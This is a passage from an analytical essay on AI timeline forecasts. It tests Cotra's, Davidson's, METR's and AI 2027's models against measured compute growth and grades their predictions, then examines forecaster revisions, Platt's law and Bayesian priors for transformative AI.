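| Compute takes two years to grow tenfold | 8 years | 4 years later |
| TAI needs only 100 times today's compute | 2 years | 2 years earlier |
| Both | 4 years | none |

Making both corrections together leaves the TAI date unchanged, although adding their separate effects would put it two years later. The results differ because slower growth delays TAI by only two years once the requirement is smaller. To find the net direction, a forecaster has to put the corrections into the same model and run it again.

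### Testing a "conservative" model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Project's model and describes its assumptions as "deliberately conservative". Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output grows by a factor of 300 to 3,000.

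METR's result doesn't depend on AI fully automating coding or developing better research judgement than any human. In the AI Futures Project's model, those two developments greatly speed up progress, leading to superintelligence by about mid-2031. If they are possible, leaving them out biases METR's model towards later dates, so it is fair to call the model conservative on this point.

But the late 2032 date assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. If Epoch is right about lead times, that assumption biases the date early. As a rough illustration, if progress slowed by a quarter from the start of 2028, the remaining 4.9 years of progress would take about 6.5 years, and the median would move to mid-2034. The date is also for automating AI research, which would probably come before a transformation of the economy, so reading it as a date for TAI would add another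 early bias.

METR concludes more narrowly that current trends would probably still produce extremely powerful AI on "medium" timelines without full coding automation or superhuman research judgement. The argument supports this if the trends last. It doesn't establish late 2032 as the latest likely date, which depends on whether those two developments would bring the date forward by more than slower growth in compute would delay it.

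## How the forecasts have compared with events

Nobody can yet score a forecast of transformative AI (TAI) against the event itself, because people don't agree that it has happened. Even an undisputed arrival would be limited evidence about which forecast was better. Cotra's model gave TAI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2030. If a rival model gave 40%, one arrival date couldn't refute either distribution, but it would change the odds between them. If TAI arrives in 2029, the odds that the rival is the better model rise fivefold. If 2030 ends without TAI, they fall by a factor of about 1.5, since Cotra's model gave that outcome 92% and the rival gave it 60%.

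But forecasts also have inputs, such as how fast algorithms improve, and some include predictions about earlier events, such as next year's benchmark scores. The older models assumed slower progress in their inputs than has occurred, while AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on most of the measurable points for its first year.

### Growth in effective compute

In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch's measurements. In 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten extended the comparison to Cotra's model. By his account, Davidson and Cotra both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, whereas Epoch's data show 10.7-fold growth.

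Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Their large error was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch puts the figure at 200%, a tripling. They also made no allowance for longer training runs, which was a smaller error.

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis requires about twelve orders of magnitude more. At a constant rate of growth, the wait is:

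years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(growth per year)

| Annual growth rates used | Physical computation | Algorithms | Effective compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8-fold | 3.0-fold | 8.3-fold | 13 years |
| Both corrected | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

Progress from the start of 2020 reaches the requirement in 2041 at the assumed rate and in late 2031 at the measured rate. Correcting only the assumption about algorithms removes nine of the ten years between those dates.

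The error may be larger than Alexander's figures suggest, because 2041 is a decade before Cotra's median. Crox puts growth in Davidson's original model at 2.5-fold a year, and Cotra's rates for spending, prices and algorithms multiply to the same figure after 2025. At that rate the wait is 30 years, ending in 2050. Alexander's figure of 3.6 may reflect faster growth in spending before 2025.

Growth at the measured rate can't continue indefinitely. Crox expects physical computation to grow more slowly after about 2030, when the next generation of data centres would cost each company hundreds of billions of dollars. This would delay the date in the example only slightly. If growth fell from 10.7-fold to 3.6-fold at the start of 2030, effective compute would reach the requirement in early 2033 instead of late 2031.

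The model also gave too little probability to early dates. It spread its estimate of the computation TAI needs over many orders of magnitude, but used single values for how fast computing prices would fall and algorithms would improve. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed this out two years after the report and concluded that the model was overconfident. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected.

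### Why Cotra's rate for algorithms was so low

Cotra had deliberately assumed slower progress than her main source, a study by Hernandez and Brown, had found. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt six leading image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 system. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, and they found that the computation needed halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a halving every two years for the larger requirements and every three to three and a half years for the smaller ones.

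She thought progress would be slower on a transformative model than on a narrow benchmark like AlexNet's, which researchers could optimise for directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so improvements would have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She saw "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and expected some readers to adjust in the opposite direction.

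Those readers would have been right. Alexander cites later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varied about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found the simplest improvements for the easy task of matching AlexNet, while the most advanced systems had much more room to improve.

Cotra's adjustment explains less than half of the error. Halving every 16 months is a gain of almost 70% a year. With that rate and the same growth in physical computation, the wait in the example is 18 years. Her adjustment therefore added about four years, and the other five came from starting with a rate that was already too slow for frontier AI.

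A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's result in advance, and that if she had started with a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed another input to keep a reasonable-sounding date. Alexander replied that she had little choice because there was only one suitable study, and that her date would have been far too late even if she had rounded its rate up. But that depends on how far she rounded, since a halving time of eight months would have nearly matched Epoch's rate.

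The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 revision included about five changes that made the date earlier, and none of them simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. She must therefore have had other ways to reach an earlier date in 2020, the commenter argued, but admitted that the accusation is worryingly hard to disprove. Cotra's stated reasons are enough to explain the adjustment.

### The recalculated date of 2030

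Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when Crox uses Epoch's numbers. But Crox changed more than the growth rates. His milestone is AI that can automate all economic tasks.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

To get the lower requirement, Crox estimated that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from automating 1% of tasks to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Crox put the 2024 systems at around 10²⁷ FLOP, so he calculated that full automation would take about 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with 10³⁶ in the original model.

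He acknowledged that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data, and that using 0.25% or 15% instead would change the forecast substantially. He reports a mean of 2030, and his central scenario falls in 2027 or 2028. His earliest scenario gave 2026, and his most cautious, which used 1%, a wider gap and slower progress, gave 2035. The measured growth rates alone bring Davidson's date forward by five to six years. The rest of the change depends on how much research one thinks AI could already do in 2024.

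### Disputes over the measured rate

Epoch's tripling may not be a fixed rate either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the networks behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The advantage of a modern transformer over an early one, however, seemed to stay the same at every scale.

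Some of the gain from better algorithms therefore appears only when developers also use more computation. If training runs grow more slowly, measured algorithmic progress may slow too, and a model that treats the two rates as independent will give dates that are too early. This finding may also be another reason to distrust rates measured on small systems, such as those in Cotra's main source.

Crox adds that algorithmic gains may differ between fields, may not carry over to the next generation of models, and may not act as a simple multiplier on computation. The AI Futures Project, which builds its own forecasts on effective compute, wrote in August 2026 that treating training computation as a single number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught". These are reasons to doubt that the threefold rate will last, but they don't make 30% a better estimate for 2020 to 2025.

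### What has been learned about the requirement

The amount of computation TAI needs is harder to check than the growth of effective compute, but each year without TAI makes the lowest estimates less plausible. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, it passed 10²⁹ FLOP during 2026. That is above the lifetime hypothesis's median of 10²⁸, but Cotra gave that hypothesis a weight of only 5%. She gave the short-horizon hypothesis 20%, and effective compute would reach its median of 10³¹ around the end of 2027. Another two years without TAI would therefore count more heavily against the model's low estimates than the past six have.

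Alexander thinks the shortest horizon has already been ruled out, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people a few seconds and are still not AGI. But Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis assumes training with quick feedback, and a system trained that way might learn to do much longer tasks.

The figure of 10²⁹ also assumes that the largest training runs have kept growing. The best guess in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) is that, by early 2026, no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The group was extremely uncertain about this because companies no longer disclose much about their training.

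### Grading AI 2027

The same document compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. A grade of 100% means a measure moved as fast as predicted, and 50% means half as fast. The group averaged several categories and got an overall pace of 58% to 66%, which it summarised as roughly 65%.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
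| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The grade is higher when calculated across the individual predictions, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average the categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it didn't want those to dominate the result.

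The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 104% of the pace in a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace on an erroneous graph that the group had shared with the scenario.

AI's contribution to software research had the lowest grade, 17%. A member of the group explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly due to a lower estimate of where AI had started. After AI 2027 came out, METR published a trial in which programmers took longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project later concluded that AI in late 2025 was about as useful as the scenario had assumed it would be in early 2025.

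At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario would go from full automation of coding in late 2027 to superintelligence in mid-2029. When the group's model also allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, those dates became mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. Kokotajlo used 75%, which would put the arrival of an automated coder in mid-2027. Some of the rise from 65% may come from a change in method. The group had dropped its older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, when SWE-bench scores had risen only 2.5 of the expected 13 points. It had also begun to grade AI's usefulness inside companies separately from its usefulness to the public.

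Some of the scenario's events did not happen. In the scenario, the Chinese government had brought the country's AI projects together and given them priority for computing power by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was close to the seven months the group found.

The scenario was set near its authors' modal year, so a grade below 100% doesn't show that their forecasts were too early. Its superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication, while Lifland's median at the time was 2030, about 63 months after. Events would have matched his median if they had moved at about 37% of the scenario's pace. They moved at 65%, which is slower than the scenario but faster than his median implied, assuming that progress on these measures translates steadily into progress towards the milestone.

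The comparison changed again in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. They relied on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was running at twice its historical rate and that AI accounted for 80% of the speedup, which implies a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, from AI alone. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate between 1.3 and three times the historical one. With the same 80% share, that range would put the factor from AI alone between about 1.2 and 2.4.

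AI's contribution to research had been the measure furthest behind in February. Some of the swing must come from how hard that contribution is to measure. Estimates available in August of how much AI speeds up programming ranged from 1.04–1.2 times in a METR study to four times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

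### Predictions a year ahead

Forecasters who predicted only a year ahead have also made errors in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people taken around the start of 2025. The baselines in the table include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which some respondents did not have when they answered.

| Measure | Baseline | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
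|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were too low on three of the six measures, close on two and too high on one. Their largest miss was on revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. The measure they overestimated was the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, which they put at 2% when it was about 0.6%.

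Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so a general belief that AI progress is slow can't explain their underestimates. We also can't tell from their answers how a more typical group of experts would have done, because the survey's organisers recruited most of them through a newsletter and social media account devoted to AI. Epoch AI mentions a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI would help people with biological work.

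The survey is little help in choosing between early and late dates for AGI. People who expected AGI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone can predict rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI to take decades if they think benchmarks don't measure most of what makes a worker useful.

The results count against the earliest of Crox's scenarios. In that scenario, AI companies' revenue would grow at least tenfold in 2025, and AI would beat human researchers on almost every benchmark then in existence. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, within the three- to tenfold range of his central scenario, and the best system solved only about 41% of the FrontierMath benchmark.

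Bolder individual predictions did worse. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It also records two failed predictions by other people. One programmer predicted that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025 and was willing to bet up to $100,000 on it. Another person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The failure of the 60% forecast is weak evidence of bias, since a well-calibrated forecaster's 60% predictions fail four times in ten.

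### When forecasters keep changing their minds

Forecasters' revisions contain further evidence about bias. The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
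| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's first two medians are reconstructions from a single probability that he gave on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

A consistent forecaster can't expect to revise a probability upwards on average, or downwards, because they should already have made any change they can foresee. But they can expect most of the revisions to go one way. Cotra's 2022 forecast is an example. Her 50% for 2040 falls to 44% if 2026 ends without TAI, but rises to 100% if TAI arrives by then. She gave that arrival a 10% chance, so the average is unchanged:

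0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 44.4% = 50%

A forecaster with these probabilities will lower the 50% and move the median later nine times out of ten. A critic who sees only those revisions may conclude that the forecaster always predicts transformative AI too early, although the original 50% may have been reasonable.

If AGI has a one-in-seven chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date stays about four and a half years away for as long as it hasn't arrived. Kokotajlo's median was four and a half years away in December 2022 and almost five years away in January 2026.

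We can estimate how much of that change came from AGI not having arrived yet. On the one-in-seven assumption, at the end of 2022 he would have given AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and three years without AGI would have reduced that to 37%. By early 2026 he gave 27%. This estimate relies on a guess about the shape of his earlier distribution, but the reasons he gave for the later dates also went beyond the passing of time. He attributed his move to 2028 mainly to the argument behind the AI 2027 model, but said that a slowdown in the gains from larger training runs had probably made him receptive to it.

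Lifland's revisions from 2021 to April 2025 need a different explanation, because a year without AGI can't by itself be a reason to expect it sooner. He moved his median earlier five times in a row. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in 16. His probability of AGI by 2036 rose from a little over 10% in 2021 to 20% in July 2022 and just over 50% in January 2026.

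This looks like the record of someone whose first forecasts were too late and who corrected them too slowly. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people who enter AI safety are more likely than others to believe in them. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The case is still only moderately strong, because one unexpected development, such as the success of large language models, can lead to several revisions as its consequences become clear.

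Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but this also adds little evidence of a shared bias. They had all seen the same systems improve, so their revisions weren't independent. *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts, says expert medians went from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. The scorecard's 2033 is also the date from Metaculus in February 2026, while the date it gives for a survey of AI researchers is 2040. Part of the 27-year change may therefore come from comparing different groups.

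The reasons for a revision are usually more informative than its direction. Cotra attributed her 2022 revision largely to further thought and discussion. In principle, a forecaster could have made that kind of revision earlier, unlike one that depended on new benchmark results.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reversed the later revisions of 2025, for both kinds of reason. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every five and a half months. After new measurements and further analysis, they shortened their estimates of this trend to four months and four and a half months respectively. Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of how far the trend has to go. He was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the length of task he required of an automated coder from three years to one.

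### Always thirty years away

The best-known form of the accusation that forecasters keep moving the date is Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that any forecast will put powerful AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge mentioned it in a 1993 speech in which he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050, and Yudkowsky took its match with Platt's law as a sign that her many adjustable inputs had simply reproduced the usual answer.

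Karnofsky disputed Platt's law in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Matthew Barnett had collected past forecasts and thought they fitted the law fairly well, given that it was proposed half in jest. Karnofsky looked at the same data and expected that a line fitted to it would be some way from Platt's, and would put forecasts made in 2020 more than thirty years ahead. He added that readers of Cotra's report had reached very different medians, so using her method didn't commit anyone to a forecast of thirty years.

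The law fits recent forecasts badly. Lifland's median fell from 39 years away in 2021 to nine at the start of 2026. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a conditional median 24 years away. The Metaculus date of 2033 was seven years away when the scorecard recorded it.

Even a forecaster who did say "thirty years" every year wouldn't necessarily be contradicting themselves, because a constant yearly chance of about 2.3% always puts the median thirty years away. But repeating that forecast would mean that nothing they had seen since the first one had changed the yearly chance, which is hard to defend after a period of rapid progress or after many decades without any.

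Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 is a fairer test of long-range prediction, because he gave dates that have passed. The dates were too early, but Karnofsky called the forecast impressive for a technology that nobody knew how to build, and compared it with the common intuition that AI was nowhere close and could be ignored. He thought so even though his own median was 2060, forty years after the end of Moravec's range.

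Moravec allowed at most 32 years for the technology to arrive, and how far off he was depends on when it does. It will have taken 42 years if it comes in 2030, and 72 years, more than twice his upper figure, if it comes in 2060.

Even an approximately correct date would be limited support for Moravec's method. Yudkowsky objected that Moravec had pictured a single supercomputer as powerful as a brain, and the dialogue's imaginary spokesman adds that this leaves out the much larger amount of computation needed for training. Omitting training makes the predicted date too early and underestimating future spending makes it too late, so a forecaster who makes both mistakes can come close by luck. Karnofsky argued only that Cotra's answer of "a few decades" should not be dismissed for repeating earlier forecasts, since on his own timelines that had been a good answer for the past few decades.

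## The burden of proof as a starting probability

Many people doubt a forecast of transformative AI before they look at any model or track record, because the claim seems so strange to them that only exceptionally good arguments could support it. Karnofsky initially reacted the same way. In 2021 he tried to make the reaction precise by asking what probability it implies and how much evidence would change that probability.

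### From a reaction to a number

He suggested that when a claim seems too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it, often crude but still relevant, that makes it look very unlikely. For example, a founder may say that their startup will be the next Google. There may be millions of startups, and almost none become anything like Google, even when their founders expect it. The founder's claim therefore has a low prior probability, and it is useful to ask what sets this startup apart from the others.

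Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes 20 to 80, or 0.25:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a founder claims that her startup will become as big as Google, which one startup in a million does. Half of the startups that get that big grow as fast as hers has, but only one in a thousand others do. The likelihood ratio is therefore 500, which raises the probability that she is right to about one in 2,000, so her claim is still almost certainly false despite the strong evidence.

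The burden of proof is the likelihood ratio someone needs to get from the prior to the probability they claim. Getting from 20% to 50% takes a ratio of 4, while getting from one in a million to 50% takes a ratio of a million. The low prior already accounts for how extraordinary a claim is, so someone who updates correctly and then lowers the answer again has counted the same doubt twice.

If there is a 10% chance that a model would predict TAI this century even though it isn't coming, the prediction has a likelihood ratio of at most 10. That could raise a prior of 20% to about 71%, but a prior of one in a thousand only to about 1%. Whether an imperfect model should persuade someone therefore depends heavily on their starting probability. Karnofsky examined four main starting points.

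### One century among many

Karnofsky thinks TAI could make this the most important century in history. He gives TAI about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it does, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying these gives about a one-third chance that humans stop being the main force and about a one-sixth chance of the galaxy-wide civilisation. He rounds this range to a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or ...".

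But by definition, few centuries can be the most important one. If each century is equally likely to be it, the prior depends on how many there will be:

| Assumption | Total centuries | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have existed for 50,000 years and will last as long again | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Humans have existed for 5 million years and will last as long again | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Civilisation will last for billions of years | tens of millions | under 1 in 10 million |

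The last row is awkward for Karnofsky, because he thinks civilisation could last that long. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar argument in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, though, as Karnofsky notes, he emphasised people instead of centuries. For example, if a hundred trillion people will ever live, someone who knows nothing else about their place in history has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of being among the million most influential.

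Karnofsky replied that we do know something about our place in history. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, we are among the earliest people, and decisions that shape everything afterwards are more likely to come early than at a random point. He thought it reasonable to give a 10% chance that people will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, that is a 0.1% chance per century.

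He described this as still about 100 times lower than his own figures. The fair comparison is with his 15% for a galaxy-wide civilisation, which is 150 times as high as 0.1%. Going from 0.1% to 15% multiplies the odds by about 180, so the evidence would have to be about 180 times as likely if his claim is true as if it is false.

He also listed signs that this century is unusual even among recent ones. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at its present rate for more than about 80 more centuries. If the decisive century has to come while that growth is still possible, each of the 80 centuries has a prior of about 1.2%. Before considering anything about AI, this lowers the burden from a ratio of 180 to a ratio of about 14.

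A more basic objection to using this prior is that it concerns the wrong claim. TAI could arrive this century without making it the most important one, since later centuries might bring several more revolutions of the same size. Let q be the probability that TAI, if it arrives this century, makes this the most important century. Then:

P(TAI this century) ≤ P(most important century) ÷ q

Karnofsky's two conditional probabilities imply a q of about one-quarter. If the prior for the most important century is 0.1%, the prior for TAI this century can then be at most 0.4%. If q is only 1%, the limit rises to 10%. Someone who finds 0.4% absurdly low can therefore keep the 0.1% prior and conclude that TAI probably wouldn't be so decisive. But AI might speed up change so much that many of the later revolutions would fall in the same century, which would keep q high.

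The prior therefore restricts beliefs about the very long-term future more than beliefs about arrival dates. Someone who predicted the industrial revolution in 1700 would not have needed to claim that nothing as important would ever happen again.

### A prior from years of failed effort

A prior for timelines should be about the arrival of the technology itself. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks what probability this person could reasonably assign to AGI arriving in the coming decades.

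The usual starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before counting any real years. After n years of real failure, the record contains n + 2 observations, one of which is a success, so the chance of success in the next year is 1 ÷ (n + 2). By the start of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, which gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

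But the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance of building it within ten. Counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, so Davidson lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, f.

To do this, keep the one imaginary success and increase the number of imaginary failures to 1/f − 1. The imaginary observations then total 1/f, and the share of successes among them is f, as it should be. Each real year of failure adds one more observation, so after n failed years:

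chance of success in the next year = 1 ÷ (1/f + n)

The imaginary observations represent a range of beliefs about p, the true but unknown yearly chance. At the start, the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)^(1/f − 2). A year of failure has probability 1 − p, so observing one multiplies each weight by 1 − p and shifts belief towards lower values of p. After n failures, the average value of p is exactly the fraction above.

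Davidson's central choice for f is 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364. The chance that all 16 years from 2020 to 2036 fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

which leaves 4.2% for success. In general, the chance of success within the next m years is m ÷ (1/f − 1 + n + m).

The years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries isn't surprised when six decades pass without it. The common objection that people have tried for decades and always failed is therefore strong only against someone who expected quick success. Davidson concludes that a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from a belief, held before anyone started trying, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

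### Choosing the first-year chance

Since f matters so much, Davidson tried to estimate it from other kinds of achievement:

| Comparison | Implied value of f |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300 to 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 |
| Past developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
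| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

He thought the most relevant comparison was with technologies that a scientific field set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but he had picked successes, so he also considered a more cautious 25% chance of success within a century, which gives a starting probability of 1/300. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

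His preferred range for f, from 1/1000 to 1/100, gives a 1.5% to 9% probability of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's guide gives 4% as his best guess for f, but 4% is the resulting probability of AGI by 2036. A first-year chance of 4% would have meant even odds of AGI within 24 years of the Dartmouth workshop.

### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years measure effort poorly in a fast-growing field, so Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one attempt. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had grown by 4.3%. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many attempts as a year in a typical field. The 64 years of failure then count as 159 attempts, and the 16 years to 2036 as 40. With f still at 1/300, the formula gives 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the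 figure for calendar years.

He similarly counted each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as an attempt. He took the 1956 level to be the amount of computation one dollar bought that year, which meant growth of almost 18 orders of magnitude by 2020. He expected between three and six more by 2036, so computation would grow between a fifth and a third as much in the next 16 years as it had in the previous 64. Counting attempts this way raised his central estimate for 2036 to 15%, partly because he included some variants in which serious attempts at AGI began only recently.

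Davidson then combined the three counts, giving each 30% of the weight and the possibility that AGI is impossible the remaining 10%. He then took weight away from the assumptions that had made AGI by 2020 more likely. The resulting probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with plausible ranges of 1% to 18% and 5% to 35%.

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* gives a result of 13% for 2060, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of about 11% by 2050. In the table below, the calendar-year column uses f = 1/300, and the last column is the likelihood ratio needed to get from the combined prior to Karnofsky's forecast.

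| AGI or TAI by | Calendar years only | Combined prior | Karnofsky's forecast | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 4% | 8% | over 10% | at least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 10% | 13% | about 50% | 7 |
| 2100 | 18% | 20% | about two-thirds | 8 |

Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years doubles the probability for 2036 but hardly changes it for 2100. The burden is lightest for the earliest of Karnofsky's dates because he claimed so little for 2036, even though early arrival may seem the wildest part of the forecast. The burden is much heavier for Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of a 27% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. With f at 1/300 and another six failed years, the prior for those three years is 0.8% by calendar years and about 1.5% by researcher-years, so he needs a ratio of between 20 and 50.

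Cotra's biological anchors model gives 78% by 2100, and moving there from the combined prior of 20% means multiplying the odds by about 14. But updating from this prior on Cotra's report counts some of the same evidence twice, because a quarter of the initial weight in Davidson's central calculation goes to variants that use biological estimates of the computation AGI might need, including Cotra's figure for evolution. An equal mix of calendar years and researcher-years avoids this double counting and gives about 6% by 2036 instead of 8%.

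The 8% also needs updating for the years since 2020. Davidson calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025. He included that calculation because the method doesn't account for how far current systems are from AGI, so it gives too high a probability to the next few years.

### Objections to the rule

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method "useless". The commenter argued that AI research had no clear first attempt, and that nobody could give such an attempt a sensible probability, let alone one related to the success of every later attempt.

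Davidson agreed that the model of repeated, independent attempts is unrealistic. AGI probably depends on many separate advances, so the first few years had almost no chance of producing it. He tested versions in which several independent parts all have to succeed, while keeping the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because with the century's total fixed, a lower probability in the early years means a higher one in later years.

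These versions make no assumption about how many parts remain unsolved, and that number matters much more. Under Laplace's rule, a single part that has been unsolved since 1956 has a 20% chance of being solved by 2036. If three independent parts remain, the chance that all three are solved by then is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Someone with good reason to believe in several unrelated obstacles can therefore justify a very low probability, but that reason has to come from knowledge of AI, which this prior excludes by design.

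Others might argue that people have been trying to automate their work since the first societies, not since 1956. If every year since 5000 BC counts as a full attempt, the probability by 2036 drops to about 0.2%. Because technology advanced far more slowly in the ancient world, Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. All the time before 1956 then amounted to only 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability rose to about 3%.

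A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should work for other technologies of the same kind, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson had used a version of this test to set an upper limit on f. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies, and each has a 1% chance of arriving each year, one should arrive every decade on average, which he thought was too often. He put little trust in the exact limit because it is hard to say which technologies belong on the list.

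The prior could also be too low. Another commenter on the same forum post reasoned that interest in AI timing grows as AGI approaches. If the number of interested people grows exponentially, half of everyone who ever asks when AGI will arrive will ask during the last doubling before it does, so anyone asking should expect AGI to be near. But interest in AI was growing in the 1960s too, and people who reasoned this way then would have been badly wrong.

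### Steady growth and accelerating growth

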